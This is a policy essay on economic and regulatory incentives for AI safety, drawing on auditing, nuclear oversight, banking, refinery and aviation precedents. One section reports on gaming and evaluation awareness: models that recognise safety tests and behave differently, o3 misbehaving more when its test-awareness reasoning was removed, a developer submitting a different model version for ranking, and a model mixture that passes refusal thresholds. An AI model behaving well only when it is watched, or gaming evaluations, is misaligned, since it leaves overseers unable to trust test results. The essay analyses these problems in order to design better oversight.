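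Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) describes the new pilot, in which the state's consumer protection department can approve up to five organizations from October 2027. Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and a way to measure it, whereas Hadfield and Clark would have the government set the goal. The department can withdraw its approval if a certified model causes the kind of harm the certificate covers and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the organization's methods.

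A developer can show its certificate to a court when a private person sues over an injury or property damage, but the court can still find that the developer was careless. The certificate does not help against the state's attorney general, nor does it protect a developer that misled the organization or ignored its corrections. These limits preserve most of a developer's existing reasons to be careful, but they may also leave developers with little reason to take part.

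### Why paying for violations can fail

If developers' money makes overseers lenient, the government could pay the overseers itself. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used game theory in *Both Eyes Open* to show how one obvious method, paying overseers for each violation they find, could fail.

In the model, each overseer chooses whether to be diligent or lazy. A diligent overseer has a 60 percent chance of catching a careless company, while a lazy one catches nobody. Companies can see which kind of overseer they have before they decide whether to take precautions. Skipping precautions gets a product to market sooner, so some companies will take precautions only if their overseer is diligent.

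Suppose diligence costs an overseer $1 million and the government pays a bounty of $1.2 million for each careless company it catches. The overseer spends the $1 million, and the companies notice and start taking precautions. The overseer then has nobody to catch, so it earns no bounty and loses $1 million. It stops looking, and the companies become careless again. A bigger bounty would not help, because an overseer that companies fear has no violations to report. A lazy overseer that occasionally caught a company by luck would even earn more than a diligent one.

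Now suppose the government pays every overseer $1.2 million but takes the money back if the overseer fails to catch a careless company. The diligent overseer again spends $1 million, and its companies take precautions. The overseer has no careless companies to miss, so it keeps the payment and makes a $0.2 million profit. A lazy overseer's companies are careless, and it fails to catch them, so it loses the payment.

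The table applies the formulas of Bova and colleagues to these figures. It shows each overseer's average profit or loss in millions of dollars.

| How companies behave | Bounty, diligent overseer | Bounty, lazy overseer | Paid unless it misses, diligent overseer | Paid unless it misses, lazy overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful only under a diligent overseer | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Always careful | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
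| Always careless | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The second row shows a weakness in the better scheme. If companies are careful out of habit, a lazy overseer makes the largest profit, because there is no carelessness for it to miss. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 overseers and 50 companies that tended to copy their more successful peers. When companies were behaving well, some overseers relaxed, and companies then became careless again. Even so, overseers under this scheme were often diligent in the situations where society most needed them to be, while almost none were under the bounty.

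The scheme also depends on the government finding out what overseers miss. In the model, the government always does. If it found out only one time in ten, a lazy overseer would usually keep its payment, so the payment would have to be more than $10 million, instead of $1 million, to make diligence worthwhile. An AI system's hidden ability to help terrorists might not come to light for years, so an AI regulator would need to check some of the overseers' work without waiting for an accident.

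Bova and colleagues also leave out one of the main reasons for leniency. The companies in their model do not choose their overseers, so an overseer cannot win customers by being lenient.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to choose and pay a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Auditors could lose their licence for false reports, but their reports were rarely checked. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, although proper measurements at a textile plant cost around $800. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

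Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years. They chose about half the plants at random and made four changes there:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of about $900 that covered the cost of doing the work.
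- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors about $1,050 an audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers had engineers repeat some of those readings as well. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants were over the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution that includes soot, but the engineers found that 59 percent were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'.

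Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a pollution limit. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore did not come only from recruiting more honest people.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10 percent of the plants. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had ignored them.

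Duflo and colleagues made the four changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one, although they found some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They think the changes reinforced one another. Without repeat readings, a plant could bribe the auditor it had been given. If plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Some false reporting continued even with all four changes.

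A government could copy this arrangement by charging AI developers a fee, assigning evaluators to them and paying a second team to repeat some of the tests. In one respect this would be easier than in Gujarat, because the second team could test exactly the same model, whereas a factory's smoke changes from day to day.

But a repeated test mainly shows whether the first team reported its results honestly. In Gujarat, everyone knew which pollutants to measure and how. Two teams of AI evaluators could honestly run the same weak test and agree that a dangerous model was safe. The government could reduce this problem by asking the second team to look for dangers in its own way. Assigning evaluators would also weaken the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on to produce better tests. Officials could, however, give more work to evaluators who found real problems others missed.

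### Should insurers do the judging?

Critics of private oversight mention credit-rating agencies most often. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage-backed securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business to lose.

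Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, expects AI developers to shop for lenient verification organizations in the same way. He would instead make developers buy liability insurance and let the insurers judge the developers, since insurers lose their own money when they underestimate a risk.

Supporters of verification organizations reply that the government can revoke the licence of one that is too lenient. They also point to Underwriters Laboratories, a private company that has tested electrical products for more than a century. People trust its safety mark even though manufacturers pay for the tests.

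Weil answers that Underwriters Laboratories earned this trust while it worked for fire insurers, who backed it from 1894 because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers pay it now, but whoever buys a toaster is usually the person it might burn, so customers want the safety mark to be reliable. Many victims of an AI disaster would not be customers, so a similar mark might not work for AI.

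His answer about licences is weaker. He argues that if officials knew enough to catch a lenient verifier, there would be much less reason to use private verifiers. But checking a sample of the work takes fewer experts than doing all of it. In Gujarat, auditors became much more honest under a package of changes that included repeating a fifth of the readings.

Insurers would not solve the whole problem either, because they could not pay for the largest catastrophes. Weil accepts that in those cases they would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of extreme risks. He says the government would not need AI expertise to supervise insurers, but would need it to oversee the extreme risks.

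### A regulator modelled on FINRA

Another way to stop developers from choosing a lenient overseer is to allow only one overseer. Most US securities brokers that deal with the public, for example, must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments.

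In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar organization to test the most powerful AI models before their public release. A board of independent technical experts would oversee the testing, and the industry would provide most of the money for staff and computing power. The organization would develop its tests with government agencies and national laboratories. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea.

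The Trump administration was considering its own version that month. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Developers had complained about the government's improvised restrictions. In June, new export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models, and OpenAI had changed one of its own before release at the government's request. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator or what tests it would run.

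On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported no consensus on how to proceed. Two days earlier, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to large companies writing them. Those companies could, for example, favour tests that are too expensive for smaller rivals.

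If the law made every developer join and pay a fixed fee, no developer could threaten to switch to another overseer. The developers could still jointly push for easy tests. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it doesn't depend on any one of them, but an AI body would get most of its money from a few companies. Independent experts could better resist this pressure if the developers did not appoint them.

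The body would also need a competent government supervisor. The SEC employs mainly lawyers, accountants and financial examiners, who would have trouble telling whether a test for biological weapons risk was sound. Even in finance, where it has the right expertise, the SEC failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's enormous investment fraud despite repeated warnings.

FINRA has missed frauds too. In 2009, a review committee found that FINRA had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud several years before it collapsed. Some FINRA staff had doubted their authority over the investments he was selling. An AI body could have a similar gap in its authority if it tested models only before public release, because a developer might use a dangerous model internally for months without releasing it.

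Courts may also limit what a private regulator can do. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution probably does not let a private body do this alone. A private AI regulator might similarly need a government agency's agreement before it could block a release.

### How far the plans have got

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organizations, which would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal officials. Weil says that under such proposals, developers would typically choose and pay the organizations. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met a private body's standards, much as Ball proposed. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote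 his proposal, supported the bill.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft on October 16. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence under the draft. This would let new evaluators start work quickly, which could help while experts are scarce. But it would also remove the main penalty that Ball and Hadfield and Clark rely on, which is that an evaluator that is too lenient can lose its licence. The government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called this part "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

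| Plan | Government approval of overseers | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's pilot | Up to five approved organizations | Passed; begins in October 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Licence required | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| California's SB 813 | Accreditation by the attorney general | Failed in the 2026 session |
| Administration's AI regulator | One body reporting to the SEC | Under White House review in July 2026 |
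| Developers' standards body | Federal supervision in Hassabis's proposal | In development in September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No licence required | Leaked in October 2026; under revision |

Virginia has also asked a state commission to study verification organizations.

Weil points out that Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to require insurance. An amendment could also have officials assign the verification organizations and pay them from a fee on developers, with a second team repeating some of their tests. Connecticut could try assignment first by randomly assigning its approved organizations to some of the developers that join its pilot. With so few developers, it would learn much less than the researchers did from 473 factories, but it could at least find out whether an organization reports more problems when the developer didn't choose it.

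## Rewards and supervision that depend on measured safety

Honest overseers would give a government better information about which developers are safe. The government could then reward the safer developers and supervise the others more closely.

### The case for paying developers

A government can reward a developer with a tax credit, a grant, a contract or, as in Ball's proposal, protection from lawsuits. In an April 2026 article for AI Frontiers, the law professor Yonathan Arbel argues that rewards are the realistic choice while American politicians see AI as a race against China. Tax credits don't slow developers down, so companies have little reason to fight them. Arbel also thinks nobody yet knows enough to write good mandates. Paying for safety research now could produce methods that courts and regulators later expect every developer to use.

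The political argument is stronger in Washington than in the states, since California, New York and Illinois have all passed AI safety laws. But those laws mostly require developers to follow their own plans, so a reward for doing better could still help.

In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose one tax credit for safety research and another for customers who buy secure AI products. The government would take back tax benefits from developers that turned out to be unsafe. Arbel's model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a credit for developing treatments for rare diseases. Regulators have since approved hundreds of these drugs, but the act also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales, so the approvals don't show how much the credit alone achieved.

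The main objection to a credit for safety spending is that it pays companies for what they would do anyway. Suppose a developer spends $500 million a year on safety and the government repays 20 percent of it. The developer collects $100 million without changing anything. If the developer responds by spending another $100 million, the government pays $120 million for $100 million of new work. A credit only for spending above the previous year's level would cost $20 million.

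Arbel replies that the drug credit also went to rich companies, and that its purpose was to change where they spent their next dollar. He points out that OpenAI gave its safety team only 1 or 2 percent of its computing power instead of the 20 percent it had promised. OpenAI could have spent more on safety, but a credit might not have persuaded it to, because each dollar of safety research would still have cost it 80 cents that it might have preferred to spend on its next model. A developer that runs at a loss also owes little tax, so a credit is worth little to it unless the government pays the credit in cash.

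Companies could also relabel other work as safety research. Training with human feedback makes a chatbot both safer and more useful, so a developer could claim the credit for work it was doing to win customers. Relabelling can be simple, so it could happen even if Arbel is right to doubt that companies would devise elaborate schemes to collect modest subsidies. When China offered tax cuts to firms whose research spending passed a threshold, many reclassified administrative costs as research. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, estimated that relabelling accounted for about 24 percent of the research spending those firms reported.

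Government purchasing is less prone to this problem, because officials pay for a product and can test it first. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) lists purchasing, insurance, auditing and investors' scrutiny as four market pressures that could make AI safer. Arbel suggests giving safer developers priority for federal contracts and faster security clearances. He would also give customers a discount, perhaps 10 percent, on AI services certified as safe. Foreign developers who wanted American customers would then have a reason to seek certification, much as foreign manufacturers redesigned appliances to qualify for US energy-efficiency credits.

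But a government doesn't always use its purchasing power to make AI safer. Arbel cites the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War as proof of how much federal contracts matter to developers. The department wanted Anthropic to loosen its limits on military use of its models.

Arbel would also award medals for safety research. He notes that workplaces in a federal recognition programme have injury rates about 50 percent below their industry's average. This is weak evidence that recognition prevents injuries, because workplaces generally need a below-average injury rate to join.

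### What customers already pay for

A reward does the least good where customers already pay for safety. Tsoy also uses his model of one developer and several competing firms to work out how much safety the market would produce without regulation. Each firm loses money when the chatbot it rents gives bad advice, so its cost of serving a customer is:

c = a + b / n^β

Here n is the amount of safety training data, a is the cost with perfect training, b is how much the chatbot's mistakes cost the firm, and β is how quickly more data reduces them. If the developer has done little safety training itself, the firm brings the total to:

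n = (β · b · A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

A is how strongly higher costs reduce the firm's profit, and λ is the price of a unit of data. If β is 1, a firm whose mistakes become four times as costly will want twice as much data.

Competing firms generally buy more safety than would maximise the whole industry's profits, because each wants an advantage over its rivals. The developer may invest too little, because it has to bargain with the firms for a share of the benefit. It invests more when it charges a subscription than a fee for each use. A subsidy to the developer could therefore help, and Tsoy suggests the government could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

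These results assume that the firms are similar, that more data reliably reduces mistakes, and that AI doesn't let one firm drive the others out of business. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, but its formula suggests why customers would do little about them. When all the harm falls on outsiders, b is zero and customers pay for no safety. A government would therefore get more from subsidising protection against terrorists than from subsidising more accurate travel advice.

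### Conditional subsidies and prizes

Suppose a developer plans to spend $100 million on protection against terrorists and the government wants it to spend $140 million. The extra $40 million would bring the developer only $10 million in benefits. If the government offers $35 million on condition that total spending reaches $140 million, the developer gains $5 million by accepting. If the government instead gives the $35 million for safety work in general, the developer can spend it on work it had already planned and move its own money to its next model.

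*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of work with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, compares such subsidies in a model of developers racing one another. Subsidies restricted to safety research worked better than general subsidies for computing power. Subsidies conditional on a certified level of safety, or penalties for missing that level, could work much better still. The condition has to cover the safety a developer achieves after receiving the money, because a developer with a good record could otherwise use the subsidy to race ahead. The model assumes that an auditor can tell from a developer's spending plans how safe the result will be.

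A developer that reaches the certified level gains nothing by going further. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a contest to address this. Every developer submits its model to the regulator, which bans models below a minimum safety score. The regulator then pairs the rest at random and gives the developer of the safer model in each pair a prize, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Economists call this an all-pay auction because the losers don't get back what they spent on safety.

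In a simplified version of the auction, two evenly matched developers have met the minimum standard, and each values the prize at $6 million. If both stopped at the minimum, either could win by spending slightly more. In the standard solution, each spends an unpredictable amount between zero and $6 million above the minimum, averaging $3 million. The government pays $6 million and gets, on average, $6 million of extra safety work. In experiments with a fuller version, in which developers don't know how much the prize is worth to their rivals, Bornstein and colleagues found that the auction raised safety scores by about 20 percent and participation by 15 percent, compared with a minimum standard alone.

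They assume that a higher score always costs more, and that the developer and the regulator test the model on the same kind of data. A developer that could cheaply train its model to pass the test would win the prize without making the model safer. If the prize were faster approval, that model would also receive less scrutiny. The contest may also have less effect on the weakest developer. In the simplified version, the loser spends only $2 million above the minimum on average, and a terrorist could choose the loser's model.

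*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which careful developers can penalize careless rivals by slowing them down or reward other careful developers by speeding them up. Either way, they lose some of their own speed. In this model, penalties can prevent disasters but can also hold back useful innovation, while rewards can speed up development and keep it safe.

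That conclusion assumes that a disaster harms only the careless developer, which loses everything it has gained. Under this assumption, if carelessness makes development 50 percent faster, it is the better choice even for society whenever the chance of disaster is below 33 percent. That threshold would be absurd for a disaster that could kill millions of outsiders, so the model makes penalties look more harmful than they would be for catastrophic risks.

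### How the US supervises nuclear reactors

A government can also reward a safe company by inspecting it less. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this since 2000 through its Reactor Oversight Process. The NRC's *ROP Framework* explains that plant owners report performance indicators every three months, including unplanned shutdowns, failures of safety systems and leaks of reactor coolant. Inspectors stationed at each plant check these figures and look for problems the figures don't cover.

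Each indicator and each inspection finding gets a colour. Green means performance is as expected or a problem has very little effect on safety. White, yellow and red mark increasingly serious problems. Together, the colours determine which of five columns each reactor goes in, and the NRC publishes the columns on its *Action Matrix* web page.

| Column | Official name | What happens |
|---|---|---|
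| 1 | Licensee response | Standard inspections only |
| 2 | Regulatory response | The regional office adds inspections |
| 3 | Degraded performance | The regional office steps up its response again |
| 4 | Multiple/repetitive degraded cornerstone | Headquarters joins in, with a much larger inspection |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The plant may not operate |

In March 2013, a crane-like lifting frame collapsed at Arkansas Nuclear One and dropped part of a generator, killing a worker. The NRC issued yellow findings over the accident and then over the plant's flood protection, and together these moved the plant to column 4. In early 2016, according to the NRC (2016), 25 inspectors were to spend about 3,600 hours examining how the plant found and fixed its problems.

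The plant's owner spent far more on its response than the inspection cost. Entergy's *Commitments and Contingencies* puts the extra expense at about $53 million in 2015 and $44 million in 2016. Entergy later reported that it spent another $7 million in 2017 and that the plant returned to column 1 in June 2018. The NRC charges owners for its staff's time, and the American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026) gives a proposed rate of $336 an hour. At that rate, 3,600 hours would cost about $1.2 million, roughly 1 percent of the $104 million the owner spent.

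Extra inspections can motivate a company even without a fine, because the owner of a plant in column 4 has to prepare for the inspectors, answer their questions and fix what they find, and it knows that a further decline could close the plant. Some of the $104 million wasn't a penalty, since it paid for repairs and improvements the plant needed anyway. But the owner would probably have spent less if it had fixed its problems before the NRC stepped in.

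Entergy also owned the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, which entered column 4 in September 2015. The company expected to spend $45 million to $60 million responding to the rating, and a month later it decided to close the plant by 2019. It blamed rising costs, low revenue and a badly designed electricity market, so the rating was at most one of several reasons.

Before 2000, the NRC relied more on fines, which often came long after a violation and were much smaller than the cost of repairs or a shutdown. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* notes that the NRC's old rating system graded each reactor only about once every two years, and that the Dresden plant in Illinois spent nearly eight of that system's last ten years on a watch list. The NRC now mostly saves fines for conduct that would hide problems, such as deliberately misreporting information or punishing workers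 who raise safety concerns.

It is hard to tell how much safer the colour ratings have made reactors, since unplanned shutdowns had already fallen sharply before 2000. The ratings can also miss serious dangers. The Davis-Besse plant had a green record until workers found that acid had eaten into its reactor lid.

In March 2026, the NRC voted for changes that, together with others from 2025 and some still under consideration, would cut standard inspection hours by 38 percent. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says that plants' performance has improved since 2000 and that some inspections rarely found anything. Inspectors will also record fewer minor problems. If plants' ratings stay green, it will be harder to tell whether the plants are safe or inspectors are seeing less.

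An AI regulator could use release dates in the same way. A developer with good results might wait two weeks for approval of a new model, while one with poor results might wait eight. If each week of delay cost $50 million in sales, the six extra weeks would cost the developer $300 million, compared with California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation. The regulator would need indicators that show which developer is more dangerous.

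### Why a clean record proves little

Catastrophes are too rare for the most obvious indicator, whether a developer has caused one, to reveal much about its safety. A developer with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904), and a developer ten times as safe has about a 99 percent chance. If a regulator initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be either kind, then after ten years without a catastrophe it should still put the chance that the developer is the more dangerous kind at about 48 percent.

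Paying developers for each year without a disaster would therefore be very expensive. If the government paid a developer $100 million for each such year, cutting the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise the developer's expected payment by only $0.9 million. If that improvement cost the developer $500 million a year, the government would have to offer more than $55 billion a year to make it worthwhile.

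Governments instead have to reward something more common that they think is correlated with the risk, such as a test score or a count of small accidents. Insurers setting premiums and boards setting executives' bonuses have the same problem. Once money depends on the substitute, companies have a reason to improve it whether or not the risk falls.

### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for gasoline. They overfilled a tower while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. Hot liquid overflowed into a drum, shot out of the top of its stack and formed a cloud of flammable vapour, which exploded. The explosion injured 180 people and killed 15, all contractors working in and around temporary trailers near the unit.

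BP treated the refinery's low rate of personal injuries as a sign of safety. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) concluded that the rate gave a false picture of the danger of a major accident. Workers usually get hurt by falling, lifting or cutting themselves. A refinery can prevent those injuries with handrails and gloves while its alarms and valves deteriorate. The rate could mislead without BP falsifying anything, because it didn't measure the risk of a major accident.

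BP assessed its refineries often, but Carolyn Merritt, chair of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, said those assessments concentrated on personal safety (Claims Journal, 2007). Executives in London had seen other audits and studies that warned of the larger danger. Merritt said the response was "too little and too late" (EHS Today, *CSB*, 2007). In 2004, executives challenged the refineries to cut their budgets by another 25 percent.

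The federal workplace safety agency also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on workplaces where they were high. EHS Today reported that the board thought this had drawn attention away from plants where accidents were rare but could be catastrophic. A low injury rate could therefore reassure BP's managers and also make inspections less likely.

The drum had released flammable vapour at least eight times in the previous decade. These near misses were better warnings than a worker's sprained ankle because they resembled the disaster much more closely. The oil industry later adopted standard measures of leaks and of how often safety equipment has to activate.

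### German banks that measured their own risk

BP used the wrong number, whereas German banks had a suitable one, the borrower's chance of default, but had a reason to report it too low. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Banks generally prefer to hold less capital because it costs them more than borrowed money. Until 2007, the requirement for ordinary business loans in Germany didn't depend on how risky the borrower was, so choosing safer borrowers didn't reduce the capital a bank needed. New rules let banks estimate the chance of default with their own supervisor-approved models and hold less capital against safer loans.

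Under the formula in the international rules, a bank that estimated a lower chance of default could hold less capital. For a typical group of business loans worth €100 million, it had to hold about €9.2 million if it estimated the yearly chance of default at 2 percent, but only €7.4 million if it estimated 1 percent.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, studies the change. Banks moved their loans to the new rules in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the old and new rules at the same time. This helped them separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the financial crisis, which raised defaults under both.

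They found that the banks' models underestimated defaults by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often than loans made under the old one, although the banks held less capital against them. Banks charged higher interest on these riskier loans, which suggests that their lending staff knew about the risk the models missed. The underestimates were larger at banks that had more to gain from them. Large banks, which could afford to build models, increased their lending at the expense of smaller banks.

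The supervisor had approved the models in advance, but this did not prevent the bias. Approval of an AI developer's safety plan could fail for the same reason if the developer used its own estimates to decide how strict its safeguards should be. Loan defaults are common enough for researchers to discover the error within a few years, but a developer that underestimated the risk of a biological attack might look accurate until an attack happened.

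### AI models that recognise safety tests

The nearest AI equivalent of Texas City's injury rate is a count of common, minor failures, such as rude or false answers. A developer could reduce these while neglecting the security of its model weights. Another problem, Arbel notes, is that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable. A model could therefore earn a better safety score partly because of capabilities that also make it more useful to someone designing a weapon.

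Developers can also submit a different model for testing from the one they release. In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public ranking in which people compare chatbots' answers, and it came second. The version Meta had released came about thirtieth. The ranking measured popularity, not safety, but a developer could do the same with a safety test if a contract or a release date depended on the result.

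AI also creates a problem that refineries and banks never had, because the model may detect that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) presented models with a mixture of tests and real conversations. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with about 92 percent for people.

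Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to deceive people or secretly break rules. The share of tests in which it did either fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more often when the researchers removed these remarks from its reasoning. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

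By 2026, this was making some tests hard to use. In January, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment, because the results would have been weak evidence of how the model behaved elsewhere. If a government had tied a tax credit to those tests, it could have rewarded a developer because its model recognised them.

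This can happen without the developer intending it. If a developer keeps the version of a model that scores best on a test, it may select one that behaves well only when it detects a test. A larger reward for the score would make developers select more strongly for high scores.

A list of tests can also have loopholes even if every test works. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, studied regulators who see only a model's answers. Suppose a law requires an AI service to refuse at least 75 percent of dangerous requests about biology and 75 percent of those about hacking. One model refuses 99 percent of the biology requests but only 60 percent of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse, so each fails on its own. A developer that sends each request to one of the two at random refuses 79.5 percent of each kind, so its service passes. But a criminal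 can keep repeating a request until it reaches the model more likely to answer it.

Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can keep out every failing service without rejecting good ones only if every random mixture of failing services also fails. Lists of separate requirements usually don't meet this condition. The regulator could set a stricter combined standard, but that would exclude some developers that comply. The proof assumes that developers act only on their expected profit and that the regulator can't look inside the service. An inspector with access to the developer's systems could see that the service mixed two models.

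### Measures that are harder to fake

A measure is most useful when faking a good result would cost a developer about as much as becoming safer. Tests by hired hackers come close to this if the hackers choose their own methods, attack without warning and earn more when they succeed. The developer can't easily prepare for one particular attack, so the best way to do well is to improve its defences generally. The result would still be little evidence of how those defences would hold up against a foreign intelligence service with far more money than the hackers.

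Regulators could also test models after release through ordinary customer accounts. This would catch a developer that had submitted a different version for approval, and requests copied from real users would be harder for the model to recognise as a test. This testing would not work for models the developer uses only internally, so inspectors would need access to the company's records of what those models had done.

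Near misses may be the best available sign of a coming disaster, as the vapour releases at Texas City were, but a regulator usually learns of them from the company. Counting them against a developer gives it a reason not to report them. A regulator could avoid this by responding mildly to problems a company reports and harshly to those it hides, as the NRC's use of fines suggests.

Suppose reporting a near miss leads to extra inspections that cost a developer $5 million, and the regulator discovers one in ten hidden near misses. The penalty for hiding one would have to exceed $50 million to make reporting cheaper. New York's fine of up to $1 million for a first violation would be far too small. If the regulator discovered half of them, a penalty of just over $10 million would be enough. The developer's own employees are the people most likely to know about a hidden near miss, so the chance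 of discovery depends heavily on whether they can report it without losing their jobs.

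## Incentives for the people inside the company

A penalty for hiding near misses improves safety only if it affects the developer's employees. An engineer or tester usually sees a problem first, and a manager then decides whether to delay a release because of it. If the engineer expects to lose their job for speaking up, or the manager's bonus depends on the release date, a large fine on the company may change little.

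### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their instructions and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's pilots.

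The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a national reporting programme in 1975 and asked NASA to run it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that people would not trust a programme run by the agency that punishes them.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how people who report safety mistakes are protected. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who sees or makes a mistake sends a report to NASA. NASA time-stamps the slip with the person's name on it, returns it and keeps no copy. It then removes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone. The exceptions are reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

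The stamped slip is also valuable if the FAA hears of the mistake from someone else. The FAA can still record a violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

- The mistake was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
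- The person reported it within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The words "should have known" stop a pilot from extending the deadline by ignoring an obvious mistake.

NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has collected over 2.3 million, according to *CALLBACK*, the programme's newsletter. The programme's analysts include active and retired pilots, as well as retired controllers and mechanics. When a report suggests a wider hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, they alert whoever can fix it. They have issued more than 8,150 of these alerts. Researchers can also search the reports, although *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not check whether they are true.

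Many airlines also run their own reporting programmes. An employee reports a mistake to a committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually a union. If the committee accepts the report, it looks for a way to prevent the mistake from happening again, and the FAA does not punish the employee. Under a separate FAA policy, an airline that promptly discloses its own violation and fixes the cause can avoid a fine.

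That policy failed at Southwest Airlines in 2007. Southwest told the FAA that it had flown 46 planes without required inspections for cracks. It should have grounded them at once, but it kept flying them for more than a week with the approval of an FAA supervisor who was friendly with the airline. Two FAA inspectors reported this to Congress, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million. A regulator that forgives violations has to make sure that the company fixes them.

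### Whether reporting makes flying safer

Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but it is unclear how much reporting programmes contributed. Aircraft, training and cockpit warning systems have improved too, and nobody has run a controlled trial comparing similar airlines with and without the programmes. The number of reports is also a poor measure, because it can fall when people make fewer mistakes or when they stop reporting them.

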